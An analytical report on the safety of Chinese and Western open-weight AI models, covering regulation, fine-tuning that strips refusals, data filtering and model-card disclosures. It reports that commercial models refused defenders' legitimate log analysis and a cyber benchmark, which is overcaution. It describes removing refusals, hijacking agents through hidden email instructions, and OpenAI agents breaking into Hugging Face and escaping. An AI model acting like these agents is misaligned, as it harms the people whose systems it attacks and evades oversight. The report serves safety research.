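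*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) applied these thresholds to frontier models of the time in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled research. The laboratory published these results almost a year before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, and open models have become much better at cyberattacks since then.

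Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes the InternLM models, is itself an open-weight developer, so at least one such developer has used the framework. Among the better-known companies, Z.ai has come closest. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which has five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai, but none from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Before then, Western critics could say that Z.ai had no published framework. But its employees' contributions do not commit Z.ai to withholding a model that fails the framework. Stronger evidence of commitment would be a model card in which Z.ai reports its next GLM model's results against the framework's thresholds.

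Asia Society's report on this year's conference found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal authority to demand early access to other companies' models, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also competes with the companies it would be judging.

### Political content and catastrophic misuse

Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, considers China's regulations "unusually well developed" for AI services hosted in the country, especially on political censorship and monitoring. By his argument, the Communist Party tolerates open weights because a dissident with a downloaded model would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. This also suggests that the rules are strongest where they protect the Party and much weaker against misuse of downloaded models by foreign criminals.

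The national standard fits this description. When CSET translated a draft in 2024, it judged that the draft mainly aimed to prevent content the Party finds objectionable, including pornography and hate speech as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is harsher, arguing that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". People close to the regulators told one of Asia Society's contributors that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that misuse involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons gets comparatively little attention.

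Besides censorship, the standard covers privacy, discrimination and children with rules that would look familiar in Europe. Some newer Chinese documents deal with severe risks directly. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, covers open-source models and catastrophic risks more fully than the first version (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A draft law on cybercrime would require monitoring for the bulk generation of malicious code, according to Labenz. China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to call for better monitoring and evaluation of AI risks, but AI Safety in China notes that the new article is in a chapter on general actions by the state.

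Most of this is guidance or a plan. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). According to ChinAI's summary of the interview, the rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Chinese companies have promised to red-team their models, but the promise is part of the voluntary, industry-wide AI Safety Commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) likens to the Seoul commitments.

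The industry's defence is therefore strong for harmful content in services within China, where companies must undergo reviews that their American competitors don't. It is much weaker for biological weapons and cyberattacks. If companies leave standards to the government, and the government hasn't yet set binding ones for these risks, a developer can comply with Chinese law without testing for either risk.

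### Beijing's debate over open weights

That could change, because in 2026 Chinese scholars and officials began to discuss controls on the weights themselves. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier system that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May at a roundtable organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. For basic models, developers would only have to file with regulators. Frontier models would be subject to a security assessment and export controls. Developers would generally not publish models that bear directly on national security.

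The middle tier would fill the gap in the current rules by requiring a developer to satisfy the authorities before uploading a frontier model's weights. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to go further and ban the release of any weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

By early July, the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which suggests that they were worried about losing valuable technology as well as about misuse. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, can't tell which concern lies behind the reported restrictions. The motive matters for safety because a ministry worried about leaks might keep a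 valuable model in China even if it is harmless, and allow the release abroad of a dangerous model if its technology is unremarkable.

Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that China may find open models "too dangerous to be released" as they approach the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. However, heads of Chinese labs told Asia Society's contributor that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

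In a speech at the World AI Conference on July 17, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source but also called for better safeguards against loss of control. Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. The Wire China (2026) concluded that limits on open models "may now be necessary". Ten days after the speech, the authorities let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule.

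By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience, though in mid-August Cheung and Wang found that legislation did not yet include it. In September, Beijing updated its own risk framework while rejecting American calls for a slowdown, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). By December 1, safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry "to treat as a sideshow", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

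Webster expects Beijing to restrict open releases only when it sees security risks that it can't mitigate and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He also thinks officials may feel they can wait. If American models are about six months ahead, the first serious accident will probably happen in the United States, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or require changes to it. But Hugging Face estimates a shorter gap, which would leave officials less time to react.

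## The view that safeguards matter little once weights can be downloaded

A third view of the documentation gap starts from the fact that Beijing can block a release, but neither it nor the developer can undo one. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can switch off the filters around it and train away its refusals. A determined misuser therefore gains about as much from a well-documented Western model as from an equally capable Chinese one. On this view, a model's capability at release is a much greater concern than where it was made or what its model card contains.

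Few specialists dispute the technical premises of this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees with Casper and colleagues that filters outside the model are trivial to disable, and UK AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, because its testers used only prompts and did not modify the weights. But AISI also thinks that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk. The view depends on whether anything a developer does can survive tampering, and on whether determined misusers are the only concern.

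### How long refusals last

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist tampering, mostly by adding them late in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work and found that further training could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights.

Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and trained them further on harmless text. The protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

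Only one person has to remove a model's refusals, because others can then download and share the altered copy like any other model. Some models barely need altering. AISI's testers met few refusals when they gave open models cyber tasks, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse, they got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

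Extra training brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% without making it worse at general science questions. On a test that asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scores zero because it always refuses, so its score does not reflect what it is able to do. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

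The team compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

| Biology test | Tampered gpt-oss against o3 (closed) | Tampered gpt-oss against the Chinese open models |
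| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tampered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

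The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on separate, professional-level ones. Any improvement on the test was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

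OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that attackers could not fine-tune the model to High capability in either field. OpenAI also used the results to assess whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

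These results fit the third view fairly well. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extensive safety training, and without it the model was only somewhat more capable in biology than Chinese models already available. However, OpenAI tampered only with its own model, so the study doesn't show how a tampered gpt-oss would have compared with a tampered Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst case for the Chinese models, which means gpt-oss may have added even less danger than the scores suggest.

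The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI wanted to release the model, which is a reason to value SecureBio's involvement.

Wallace and colleagues point out that if each release is judged only by how much more dangerous it is than existing models, a series of small increases could take open models past a dangerous level without any single release standing out. The existing models in OpenAI's comparison were all Chinese. A Chinese company that publishes a capable model without testing it can therefore make the next Western release look safer, and a Western company could do the same for a Chinese release.

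### How capable open models have become

The cyber results for gpt-oss are now badly out of date. By July 2026, AISI was testing open models that could get well into a simulated corporate network unaided. It estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of capability test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those for technical people with little security experience to those for experts with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

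The second test was a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best at cyber tasks even then. AISI gives this test less weight because it has fewer of these simulated networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

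CAISI's separate tests also put GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports higher ratings from two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, which each found GLM-5.2 about level with leading American models at investigating attacks or finding vulnerabilities. The gap between GLM-5.2 and those models depends on the task.

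The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and so may not need the better model.

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but it doesn't predict that the gap will stay the same. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in April that AISI had ever measured, and no open model had yet matched them. Joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July suggested that catching up would take a while. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Z.ai has since reported a much higher exploit-writing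 score for GLM-5.3.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Tampering can restore a refused answer only if the model learned the relevant information in training. Developers can therefore try to limit what tampering recovers by removing dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues, whose framework has contributors from Z.ai, consider this one of the most durable defences available for open weights.

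O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strict version dropped any document with two or more of these terms, removing 8% to 10% of the documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

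The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on everything else the researchers measured. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training.

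Ten thousand steps is a small amount of computing in absolute terms, and the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The biology data they used was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data, and it came from a project that had cost over $200,000.

Filtering failed in other ways:

- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who supplied the information and also retrained the model.
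- It doesn't seem to work for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick these up from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents.
- Adding deliberately false biology to the training data, as an extra precaution, gave no convincing benefit and often left the models knowing more.

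OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were also disappointing. The company filtered out hazardous documents and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without it. After both models' refusals were removed, they did about equally well on biology. But halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, and the comparison didn't test the document filter separately. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter probably matter a great deal. They also say it is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

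Researchers have since found ways to strengthen the effect of filtering training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models to get worse at it while they learned everything else. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models of protein sequences worse at viral proteins without harming their work on others. The effect was greater in larger models, up to three billion parameters.

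That trend is encouraging, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size. If filtering does work in large models, two models with similar general ability could differ greatly in how much they help someone who misuses them. In the third view, "equally capable" would then have to mean equally capable at the dangerous task after tampering, which outsiders can't determine from an ordinary benchmark. A model card that describes the filtering in detail would help them judge this in a way that a table of refusal rates wouldn't.

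Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or it will cede the global ecosystem to China. This makes sense as a defence against determined misusers only if some of the added safety remains after they download the weights. The best evidence so far that it can comes from filtering training data.

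### People who never alter the model

The argument is weaker for people who don't plan to remove a model's safeguards. Someone with a passing harmful idea may give up after a refusal, although this is less likely with small models because uncensored copies are available. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a casual misuser will usually reach them through a hosting company, with whatever refusals and filters the company has left in place.

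Ordinary users also get the model as its developer trained it. If it handles a conversation about suicide badly or deletes files it was told to keep, that can harm them whether or not an expert could have made the model worse. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst.

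Protection against agent hijacking is the clearest case of a safeguard that matters in an open model. An AI agent that reads someone's email may open a message containing hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private files. The attacker can't change the weights, and the agent's owner has good reason to leave the protections on. CAISI tested this in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, choosing the most effective for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than the other open models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

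CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the resistance it found came from the weights, not from Z.ai's hosted filters. Two open models with equal hacking ability could therefore expose a business to quite different risks, and a buyer would want to know which one its developer had tested.

Developers also have more reason to test a model when anyone can strip out its refusals. They should find out what the model can do without them before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Singapore document treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of an open model. A bad result would give the company grounds to delay the release, filter the training data and retrain, or keep the weights private. The third view is right that a determined attacker can ignore a model card, but the company makes these decisions before an attacker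 has the weights.

### What defenders gain

Safeguards can also hinder people trying to stop an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July break-in, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. To analyze the log, the security team had to give a model large amounts of real attack code, so the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests.

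Hugging Face didn't name those models. Fortune reported that the model that blocked the work was from a leading American company, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attack data and stolen credentials also never left the company's systems.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it, but said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A guardrail that blocks an attacker's exploit code will often block an investigator's copy of the same code. The Next Web reports that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, because the model refused so consistently.

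This story compares open and closed models, so it isn't evidence that Chinese safety practices are better for defenders. A Western open model of similar ability might have done just as well. For instance, gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, though it is much weaker than GLM-5.2. Defenders can also remove refusals from an open model, but a security team in the middle of a break-in is unlikely to have time to do so.

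Z.ai itself made the defensive case when it announced GLM-5.3, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield," according to Axios. The company gave selected security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the weights after their release. That same week, researchers reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

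Clem Delangue's claim about fending off millions of attacks assumes that other organisations can adopt a defence quickly, and Henry Papadatos doubts that organisations such as hospitals can. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle this, because few potential victims have an AI company's staff and servers. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a small firm could do the same work with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. That would be worth testing, because most of the organisations Papadatos worries about couldn't run anything much larger.

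## What each developer publishes with its weights

A small firm deciding whether to trust an open model will usually start with the model card and may then read the technical report. For three recent Chinese flagship models, these documents contain a great deal of information about performance but very little about safety.

The table compares documents from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek with what OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b. *GLM-5.3* is Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face. *Kimi K3* is Moonshot AI's model card for its July flagship, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a technical report, and its column covers the sections on data, training, evaluation and limitations.

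| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4 | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe-risk capability tests | Three cyber tests, none in biology | None reported separately | None | Biology and cyber |
| Refusal and jailbreak results | None | Refusal counts for rival models only | None | Both |
| Tampering tests | None | None | None | A separate paper |
| Outside safety testers | None named | None named | None named | SecureBio |
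| Safety filtering of training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Hazardous documents removed |
| Stated reason for release | None on the card | Research, deployment and further innovation | None in the conclusion | Little added biological risk over existing open models |

The last column shows OpenAI's documents, which are closer to a best case for Western practice than an average. Meta's record with Muse Spark Open, a much newer and larger model, is more mixed because Meta published the weights before the full report. For Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA, the best comparable evidence comes from a survey of their 2025 models.

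### GLM-5.3's card

Z.ai opens the card with two improvements, better coding and an "Emergent Cyber Capability" that the company writes "developed faster than we expected". The card then has a table of 16 benchmarks, followed by instructions for running the model and a long set of footnotes.

Three of the 16 benchmarks measure offensive cyber skills. CyberGym tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities, and Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. In each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, the model has two or six hours to exploit a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI explains that the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score depends on how many of 16 steps the model completes, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

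The footnotes are detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat much of this work. Z.ai gives the software version, the sampling settings and its precautions against cheating. For CyberGym, it blocked all but a few essential websites and removed Git data, which records changes to code and might have revealed answers.

A reader can also use the footnotes to correct a comparison that favours Z.ai. In ExploitGym, the company adjusted the time limits for each model's generation speed, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours and Kimi K3 solved 70, but GLM-5.3 could generate almost three times as much text. A fairer comparison is between GLM-5.3 after two hours and Kimi K3 after six, when each could have generated a little over 800,000 tokens. GLM-5.3 was still well ahead, with 105 tasks solved after two hours.

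The card gives no refusal rates, but GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of the CyberGym tasks, so it refused at most 15.5% of them. That limit applies only to tasks that look like ordinary security research. GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits in ExploitBench, but it refused most requests in which CAISI stated a criminal purpose.

On cyber risk, Z.ai's model card at least includes capability tests, which matter more than refusal rates for an open model. It also lists CyberGym scores for three other Chinese models: 83.3% for a version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, 80.0% for Kimi K3 and 78.5% for Qwen3.8-Max. Z.ai's card has more data on Kimi K3's hacking ability than Moonshot's own card does.

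Z.ai presents the cybersecurity scores as achievements. The model card gives no threshold above which the company would have kept the weights private, and it doesn't describe what an attacker could do after training the model further. It also includes no tests of dangerous biology or chemistry. Two outside organisations supplied scores, Proximal for a coding benchmark and Artificial Analysis for a test of office work, but neither score measures safety.

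Publishing cyber scores was a change for Z.ai. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it listed the company's own results alongside its findings in each area. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding tests, but CAISI noted that the company had reported no results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

The GLM-5.3 card now lists a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's report. The difference may come from Z.ai's method, which combined everything the model achieved across three revisions of each task. Or Z.ai may not have run GLM-5.2 itself, since its ExploitBench footnote describes only a test of GLM-5.3. Either way, the two figures are close, which is some reason to trust the card's numbers.

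Z.ai has published little about how it trained GLM-5.3. The model card cites *GLM-5* (2026) as its technical report, but that report dates from February, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to later training. The company has announced that dangerous skills grew unexpectedly, but it hasn't pointed readers to a document that explains how.

### Refusals in Kimi K3's card

Moonshot's card has results for 45 benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science to spreadsheets and legal research. None is a separate test of a severe risk. The closest is Kimi Code Bench 2.0, an in-house set of 80 coding tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity or safety.

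In a footnote to that benchmark, Moonshot lists how often some competitors' closed models refused tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten and GPT-5.5 three. Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on another 13. Moonshot seems to have included these numbers because refusals could have lowered its rivals' scores.

The footnote gives no refusal counts for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because these models refused nothing. But Moonshot ran the test and could easily have stated whether its own model, Kimi K3, refused anything. A security team might have welcomed a count of zero, while someone worried about misuse would have read it as a warning.

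Moonshot's card also leaves out the most important safety evidence about Kimi K3, a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities by CAISI and UK AISI. They found that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. According to TechInformed, they released the assessment before Moonshot published the weights. It is on the website of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

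The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), covers the model's design, training and performance but not safety. The full 47-page report may contain more. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the report and the release, also titled *Kimi K3*, list a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results. They don't identify the testers, so this could be Moonshot's own work or the government assessment.

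Companies that redistribute the model can't fill these gaps from Moonshot's card. NVIDIA's own card for Kimi K3 has fields for the size of the training data and how it was collected and labelled. NVIDIA marks all of these "Undisclosed", along with the fields on test data, and explains that Moonshot's card doesn't identify the training datasets. It sensibly advises users to test and validate repeatedly before deployment, but this leaves each customer to do work that Moonshot could have done once for everyone.

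Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 through its own services before publishing the weights. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the wait to technical work with hosting partners and open-source maintainers. The outside assessment came out during this period, but the company didn't describe the wait as a safety measure. In October, it was more forthcoming about reducing K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

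### DeepSeek before and after the Nature article

*DeepSeek-V4* is much longer than either card and describes many of the models' faults. It reports that V4-Pro, the larger model, sometimes overlooks formatting instructions, is weak at condensing long texts and designs mediocre slides. It also says that DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why two of its methods for stabilising training work. In a survey of 85 of the company's developers and researchers, fewer than 9% said V4-Pro wasn't ready to be their main coding model.

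This openness does not extend to misuse. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding, web search, Chinese writing and office work. The limitations section discusses the complicated design and unstable training, and the plans for future work include faster responses and handling images. These sections don't cover whether V4-Pro can help someone make a pathogen, or how often it refuses to.

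Some of DeepSeek's engineering would be useful for safety, though the company doesn't describe it that way. DeepSeek trains and tests its agents in DSec, a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once and offers stronger isolation for security-sensitive work. DSec keeps an ordered log of every command an agent issues and the result, and DeepSeek can replay a whole session from it. Such a log has clear value after the July escape of OpenAI's agents, but DeepSeek explains it as a way to trace changes and resume interrupted training, and doesn't mention anyone checking it for dangerous behaviour.

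DeepSeek has published safety results before, in an article on R1 that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the release of the weights. The company acknowledged there that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's improved reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also warned that further training could weaken the protections in a public model.

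The article's supplementary material has results from public and in-house safety benchmarks and from multilingual and jailbreak tests. DeepSeek concluded that R1 was moderately safe on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a closed model. It was safer with the company's risk control system, a set of checks around the model. People who downloaded R1 would have to set up such checks themselves, so the first result is the relevant one for them.

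The Nature article reports safety results, so the claim that Chinese developers publish none is false. Those results are mostly safeguard evaluations, which do less to address worries about severe misuse. DeepSeek warned about further training, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

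The article also shows that DeepSeek already had tests it could have rerun. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the article, but its evaluation sections report no equivalent results for the new models. The company may have repeated the tests privately. If so, publishing the results would have taken little work, and readers could have seen whether the models had become safer or less safe since R1.

### Filtering for quality and for safety

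Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to survive tampering, so these documents should cover it prominently. All large developers filter their data, but mostly to make their models perform better. A filter that removes badly written pages may keep a well-written paper on enhancing a virus, and one that favours scientific knowledge may make the model more likely to learn from that paper.

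The filters that the Chinese reports describe are of this kind. For the V4 models, DeepSeek removed web pages of mass-produced or templated text to avoid model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of other models. It also emphasized scientific papers and technical reports in its collection of more than 32 trillion tokens. Z.ai used classifiers to select high-quality web pages for GLM-5, and another to recover useful knowledge from pages that would otherwise have been rejected as low quality.

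OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data for safety. To judge how likely such a filter is to work, outsiders would need to know which subjects it covered, how much text it removed and whether anyone checked what it missed. Without those details, they can't tell whether a model never learned a dangerous subject or merely declines to discuss it.

Chinese companies probably do more filtering than they describe. The national standard limits how much illegal or unhealthy material a training source can contain. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot, so it presumably has a process for meeting that requirement, but the account of V4's training data doesn't mention one. Because this kind of filtering is routine compliance in China, a research team may see no reason to put it in a technical report. However, a filter for subversive content wouldn't necessarily remove instructions for growing a virus.

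### Why they published the weights

Moonshot says in its report's abstract that it released Kimi K3 to help future research and speed up the adoption of frontier AI. Z.ai's stated aim for GLM-5 was to "advance the frontier of efficient, agentic general intelligence". These are reasons to want a model to spread, but they don't address whether the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse.

OpenAI addressed misuse in explaining why it released gpt-oss, comparing the model's worst-case risk with what other open models could already do. Critics can dispute this argument because OpenAI published it.

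Z.ai and Moonshot could make a similar case. Z.ai might argue that closed American models already outperform GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, and that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves. The scores on the model card support the first claim, but Z.ai doesn't connect them there to its decision to publish the weights.

### The survey of 2025 models

Casper and colleagues compared a larger group of documents, covering the most popular 2025 model from each of ten organisations. These were the organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads by October 15, 2025, among those that had released a foundation model that year. They checked each model's documentation for five kinds of safeguard: safety-related data curation, training to resist tampering, tests after tampering, staged release, and ways to trace a model's origins.

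Six of the ten documents mention safety-related data curation. Only the gpt-oss document includes tests after tampering. None of the documents, Chinese or Western, mentions any of the other three safeguards.

| Model family | Developer | Country | Safety-related data curation | Tampering tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | United States | Dedicated section | No mention |
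| gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | United States | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | United States | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | United States | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | No mention | No mention |
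| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | China | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

All five American families mention data curation, as does one of the four Chinese families, but the only South Korean family does not. If the six mentions were distributed at random among the nine American and Chinese families, all five American families would have one only about 5% of the time. But GSAI-ML is a university group, so its small project shouldn't count as evidence about Chinese companies. Excluding it raises the probability to about 11%. The pattern is suggestive, but ten documents are too few to establish a difference between countries.

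The gap is also narrower than a yes-or-no count suggests. Google and Alibaba each gave the subject one to three sentences. Some of the longer passages concern data for later stages of training, according to Casper and colleagues, whereas filtering before the main training seems to matter most for resisting tampering. NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph and reported no tampering tests. OpenAI differs from all the other developers on tampering.

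The survey's table also covers six image and video generators that people have commonly used to make deepfakes, and among these, Western developers had no better record of documentation than Chinese ones. The documentation for Alibaba's Wan and for FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, mentions safety-related curation. The four models without any such mention are two from the British company Stability AI, one from China's Tencent and one from Israel's Lightricks.

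Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer didn't use a safeguard. They recorded how much information each document contained on a subject without judging the quality of the method, and they didn't intend the table as a scorecard. They offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers aren't using these safeguards, developers are using them without writing about it, or the methods don't yet work well enough to use.

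Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. Z.ai had therefore almost certainly trained it to refuse such requests.

The survey also left out ordinary refusal training, standard safety tests and content filters, because they aren't specific to open models. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore have "no mention" in every column even though DeepSeek had published jailbreak results for it. The table is useful for comparing protections against tampering, but reading it as a list of all the safety work behind each model would understate DeepSeek's work in particular.

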